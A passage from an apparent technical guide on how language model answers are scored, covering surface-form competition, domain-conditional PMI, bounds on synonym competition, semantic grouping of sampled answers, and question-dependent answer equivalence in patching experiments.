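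2. Several strings can express the same concept. "Bathtub" would be as good an answer as "Whirlpool bath".
3. Any probability that the model gives to "Bathtub" is not available for "Whirlpool bath".
4. The usual scoring method picks the most probable option and ignores every other string.
5. "Puddle" can therefore beat "Whirlpool bath" even if the model gives most of its probability to baths of some kind.

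The first four steps are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is only that competition can change the model's choice. If competition reduced every option's probability by 90%, the ranking would stay the same. The choice changes only when the right option loses a larger share of its probability than a wrong one, which is most likely if the right option is a rare wording of a common idea. For example, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.".

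### Dividing by the probability without the question

To correct for rare wordings, Holtzman and colleagues propose domain conditional pointwise mutual information:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)]

Here x is the question, y is an option, and x_domain is a short text typical of the task, such as "? the answer is:". The score measures how much more probable the option becomes when the model sees the question. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

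| Option | After the question | After "? the answer is:" | Ratio | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 | 5.3 |
| Puddle | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Coffee cup | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Cup | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 | 0 |

"Puddle" has the highest probability, but "Whirlpool bath" has the highest score. The calculation doesn't use the probability of "Bathtub", which could be 0.40 or 0 without changing the scores, as long as the eight probabilities in the table stayed the same. PMI_DC therefore reweights the listed options and does not add up the probabilities of synonyms.

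The two approaches can disagree. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that PMI_DC penalizes an option that answers many questions. Suppose "water" has a probability of 0.30 after a question and 0.03 after the domain text, while "brine" has 0.01 and 0.0001. The ratio is 10 for "water" and 100 for "brine", so PMI_DC selects "brine", although the model is thirty times as likely to answer "water". This would happen even if neither word had any synonyms.

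### Results with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets. PMI_DC was the best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of them, depending on the size of the model. These are some accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Test set | Highest probability | Highest average log probability per token | Highest PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
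| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

HellaSwag asks for the best continuation of a passage, and many of its wrong continuations are machine-written text that reads oddly even without the passage. An option's probability without the passage therefore helps identify the right one, but PMI_DC removes this information.

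An improvement in accuracy doesn't show that competition between wordings was the cause. A more direct test uses COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. Normally, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the flipped version, it scores "the bar closed" as a continuation of "It was crowded so" and of "It was 3 AM so". Only one string is scored, so different wordings can't compete. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability of the answer from about −16 to −20. In the flipped version, the same change left the log probability of "the bar closed" at about −12.

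They conclude that competition is the main reason the other methods do worse than PMI_DC. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the single example. If competition held back the highest-probability method, flipping the questions should have raised its accuracy. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points in four of the eight models, stayed the same in one, and fell in three, including the largest, where it dropped from 85.2% to 83.6%. The flipped sentences are probably less natural, which could hide a benefit, but then the test can't show how large the benefit was.

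### When competition cannot change the choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues define the amount of competition separately from accuracy. For each option ℓ, let G_ℓ be the set of all strings with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. Then

competition = Σ [P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x)], for all options ℓ

Nobody can list every string in G_ℓ, so this is rarely possible to calculate. But competition can't exceed 1 minus the options' total probability, because the unlisted synonyms can only have probability that the options don't. This total is like option mass, except that it uses whole answers instead of their first tokens and requires that no option is the beginning of another.

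In the worst case, all the probability outside the options belongs to synonyms of the second-placed option. Competition therefore can't change the chosen option if

1 − Σ P(ℓ | x) < P(first option) − P(second option)

Suppose four options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every other string were a synonym of the second option, that option's total would be only 0.35, and the first would still be the most probable. If the last two options had 0.10 and 0.05 instead, 0.20 would be left over, and the second option could reach 0.45. The choice might then change, but only if more than 0.15 of that 0.20 belonged to the second option.

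The bound guarantees the order of the options but not the distance between them. In the first case, the log-odds between the top two options are log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. Counting synonyms could change this to anything from 0.13 to 0.69, depending on where the outside 0.10 belongs. A patching study can therefore rely on the bound to report which answer wins, if it holds both with and without the patch, but not to report how far the patch moves the log-odds.

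How often the bound holds depends mostly on the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. When the prompt contained only questions, without the options, the bound held in less than 20% of cases for every model and question set they tried. With lettered options and one worked example, it held for 78% to 100% of the MMLU questions, depending on the model.

### More probability on the options, lower accuracy

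If competition were the main problem, prompts that put more probability on the options should also improve accuracy. These results are for CommonsenseQA, with one worked example in the prompt. Each question has five options, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

| Model | Probability on options, question only | Accuracy | Probability on options, lettered list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 1.6% | 57.4% | 97.3% | 18.4% |
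| GPT-3 curie | 1.7% | 52.4% | 98.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.6% | 63.5% | 98.5% | 48.3% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 9.5% | 69.0% | 99.5% | 86.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 13.6% | 71.4% | 99.95% | 79.4% |

Accuracy fell to chance for OPT 30B and curie, even as nearly all their probability moved to the answer options. They had apparently learned to reply with a letter, but not how to match the letter to the answer. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained further after next-token prediction, became more accurate, although FLAN-T5's training data included this dataset.

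The lettered list changes the task as well as the amount of competition, so these results don't show that competition is harmless. But as with the forecasts that Guo and colleagues studied, a high total probability on the options isn't evidence that the model chose well. PMI_DC stopped helping once the models saw the options. With the question alone, it raised text-davinci-003's accuracy from 71.4% to 75.2%. With the lettered list, it lowered that model's accuracy from 79.4% to 77.0% and FLAN-T5's from 86.8% to 68.0%. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI_DC without listed options for base models, and lettered options with ordinary probabilities for instruction-tuned models, which today's chat models more closely resemble.

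Some researchers rely on the prompt alone. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) keeps the format consistent and matches leading spaces, without rescaling the probabilities. This helps with different spellings of "Paris", but matching leading spaces doesn't stop a model from writing "the French capital" instead.

### Building a set of synonyms

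Adding up the probabilities of synonyms directly requires a list of them. Writing the list by hand is simplest, and it is practical for a few dozen answers and lets readers check every decision. Such a list is useful even without a sum. *Inside-Out* (2025) tests whether a model scores every correct wording, such as "NYC" or "New York City", above every plausible wrong answer. If "New York City" had a probability of 0.30, "Chicago" 0.20 and "NYC" 0.10, New York would win on the sum by 0.40 to 0.20, but the model would fail this stricter test because "NYC" scores below "Chicago".

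Dictionaries can supply synonyms for many words at once, as they did in the studies of translation in Llama-2. In WordNet, a lexical database, two expressions are synonyms in a context if swapping them doesn't change whether the sentence is true. *The Arabic Ontology* (2022) objects that "The woman I met yesterday was very smart" stays true if "person" replaces "woman", although "person" is a more general word. It counts two terms as synonyms only if they express the same concept. In an experiment where the answer is "woman", WordNet's looser rule could count the probability of "person" toward the correct answer, even if the model has only identified the answer as human.

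Researchers can also sample answers from the model and group them by meaning. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. For pairs of answers, have a second model judge whether each one entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too.
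3. Put two answers in the same group if the entailment holds in both directions.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or count its share of the samples.

Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" once and "Madrid" twice. Grouping them by meaning gives Paris a share of 0.8 and Madrid a share of 0.2. Kuhn and colleagues used such groups to calculate semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. The semantic entropy in this example is 0.50, compared with an entropy of 1.28 if every wording counts as a separate answer.

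Ten samples are too few to measure a small effect of a patch, since a share of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.13. They also have an 82% chance of missing a wording with a probability of 0.02. A researcher can instead use a larger sample only to find wordings, then calculate the probability of each in both runs with the chain rule. The sample should include answers from the patched model, because a patch may lead to wordings that the normal model rarely uses.

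### How accurate the groups are

McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings with a human annotator's, using GPT-4o-mini's answers to 131 questions that each have several correct answers. When the answers had more than one meaning, the automatic method agreed with the annotator on 84% of pairs with a large language model as the judge and 85% with a small entailment model. There was only one annotator, so some of the disagreement may be over cases where people would also differ.

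*Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged and found 8% of the merges clearly wrong. On two sets of trivia questions with short answers, grouping by entailment detected wrong answers slightly less well than exact matching. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) checked candidate entailment models against three annotators, but each annotator judged only 55 pairs.

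Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested for systematic errors using 1,000 pairs of answers per test. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which compares texts by their overall similarity, gave an average score of 0.91 out of 1 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, such as "Paris" and "Madrid". Entailment models gave low scores to pairs of correct answers that differed in length. They averaged 0.29 when one answer was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a sentence repeating the whole question, and 0.27 when a full sentence was paired with the bare name. In a sum over synonyms, the encoder's error would add the probability of a wrong answer, and the entailment models' error would leave out correct wordings.

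They trained a new encoder on pairs of answers to the same question, treating two correct answers as equivalent, and a correct answer and an incorrect answer as different. With this encoder, the best method for detecting wrong answers reached an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. However, the training rule fails for questions with several correct answers. "Africa" and "Asia" are both correct if the question asks for a continent, but they don't mean the same thing. The AUC is also only indirect evidence about the groups, because it measures how well uncertainty predicts errors.

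Even people may not agree on a single correct grouping. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, instructs a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class. This groups ibuprofen with naproxen, which is reasonable if the question is what kind of painkiller to give, but not if it is which drug a patient took. The study calls such grouping "inherently underdetermined" and leaves larger checks by human experts to future work.

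### Equivalent answers to one question but not another

"Paris" and "the French capital" refer to the same city, but whether they are the same answer depends on the question.

| Question | "Paris" | "The French capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Answers it | Answers it |
| What is the capital of France? | Answers it | Only repeats the question |
| What is Paris? | Only repeats the question | Answers it |

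No fixed list of synonyms for "Paris" is right for all three. *PEDANTS* (2024) gives the example of "Her boyfriend" and "Kristy's boyfriend", which are equivalent if the question mentions Kristy. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) calls such pairs context-dependent paraphrases and notes that "I" and "you" can refer to the same person when different speakers use them.

According to *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically*, which answers are equivalent also depends on what the questioner and the answerer both take for granted. For example, "the French capital" tells someone where the Eiffel Tower is only if they know which city is the capital. So if a knowledge edit made a model treat Lyon as the capital of France, the model could no longer give the answer "Paris" by saying "the French capital".

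Sometimes one answer can replace another but not the other way round. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) accepts a replacement if it contains at least the same relevant information and nothing misleading or superfluous. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" could replace "France", but not the reverse. This rule makes sense for grading, but it doesn't sort answers into separate groups. The probability of "Paris" would count towards both "Paris" and "France", so the log-odds between them would no longer compare two exclusive outcomes.

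Hoche and colleagues measured how much the question helps by training a version of their encoder on the answers alone. Its average AUC was 0.742, compared with 0.759 for the version that also received the question. The difference is small, but including the question improved AUC in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. Most of their datasets probably contain few pairs like "Paris" and "the French capital", so the effect could be larger in an experiment built around descriptions.

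Activation patching can change what a wording refers to. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", the continuation "the capital" means Paris, and after "The Colosseum is in", it means Rome. If a researcher patches an activation from the first prompt into the second and the model continues with "the capital", the researcher can't tell from the text whether the patch changed the answer from Rome to Paris. Counting this wording for either city would assume the result the experiment is meant to test. It is safer to leave it out of both cities' sets of wordings and report its probability separately.
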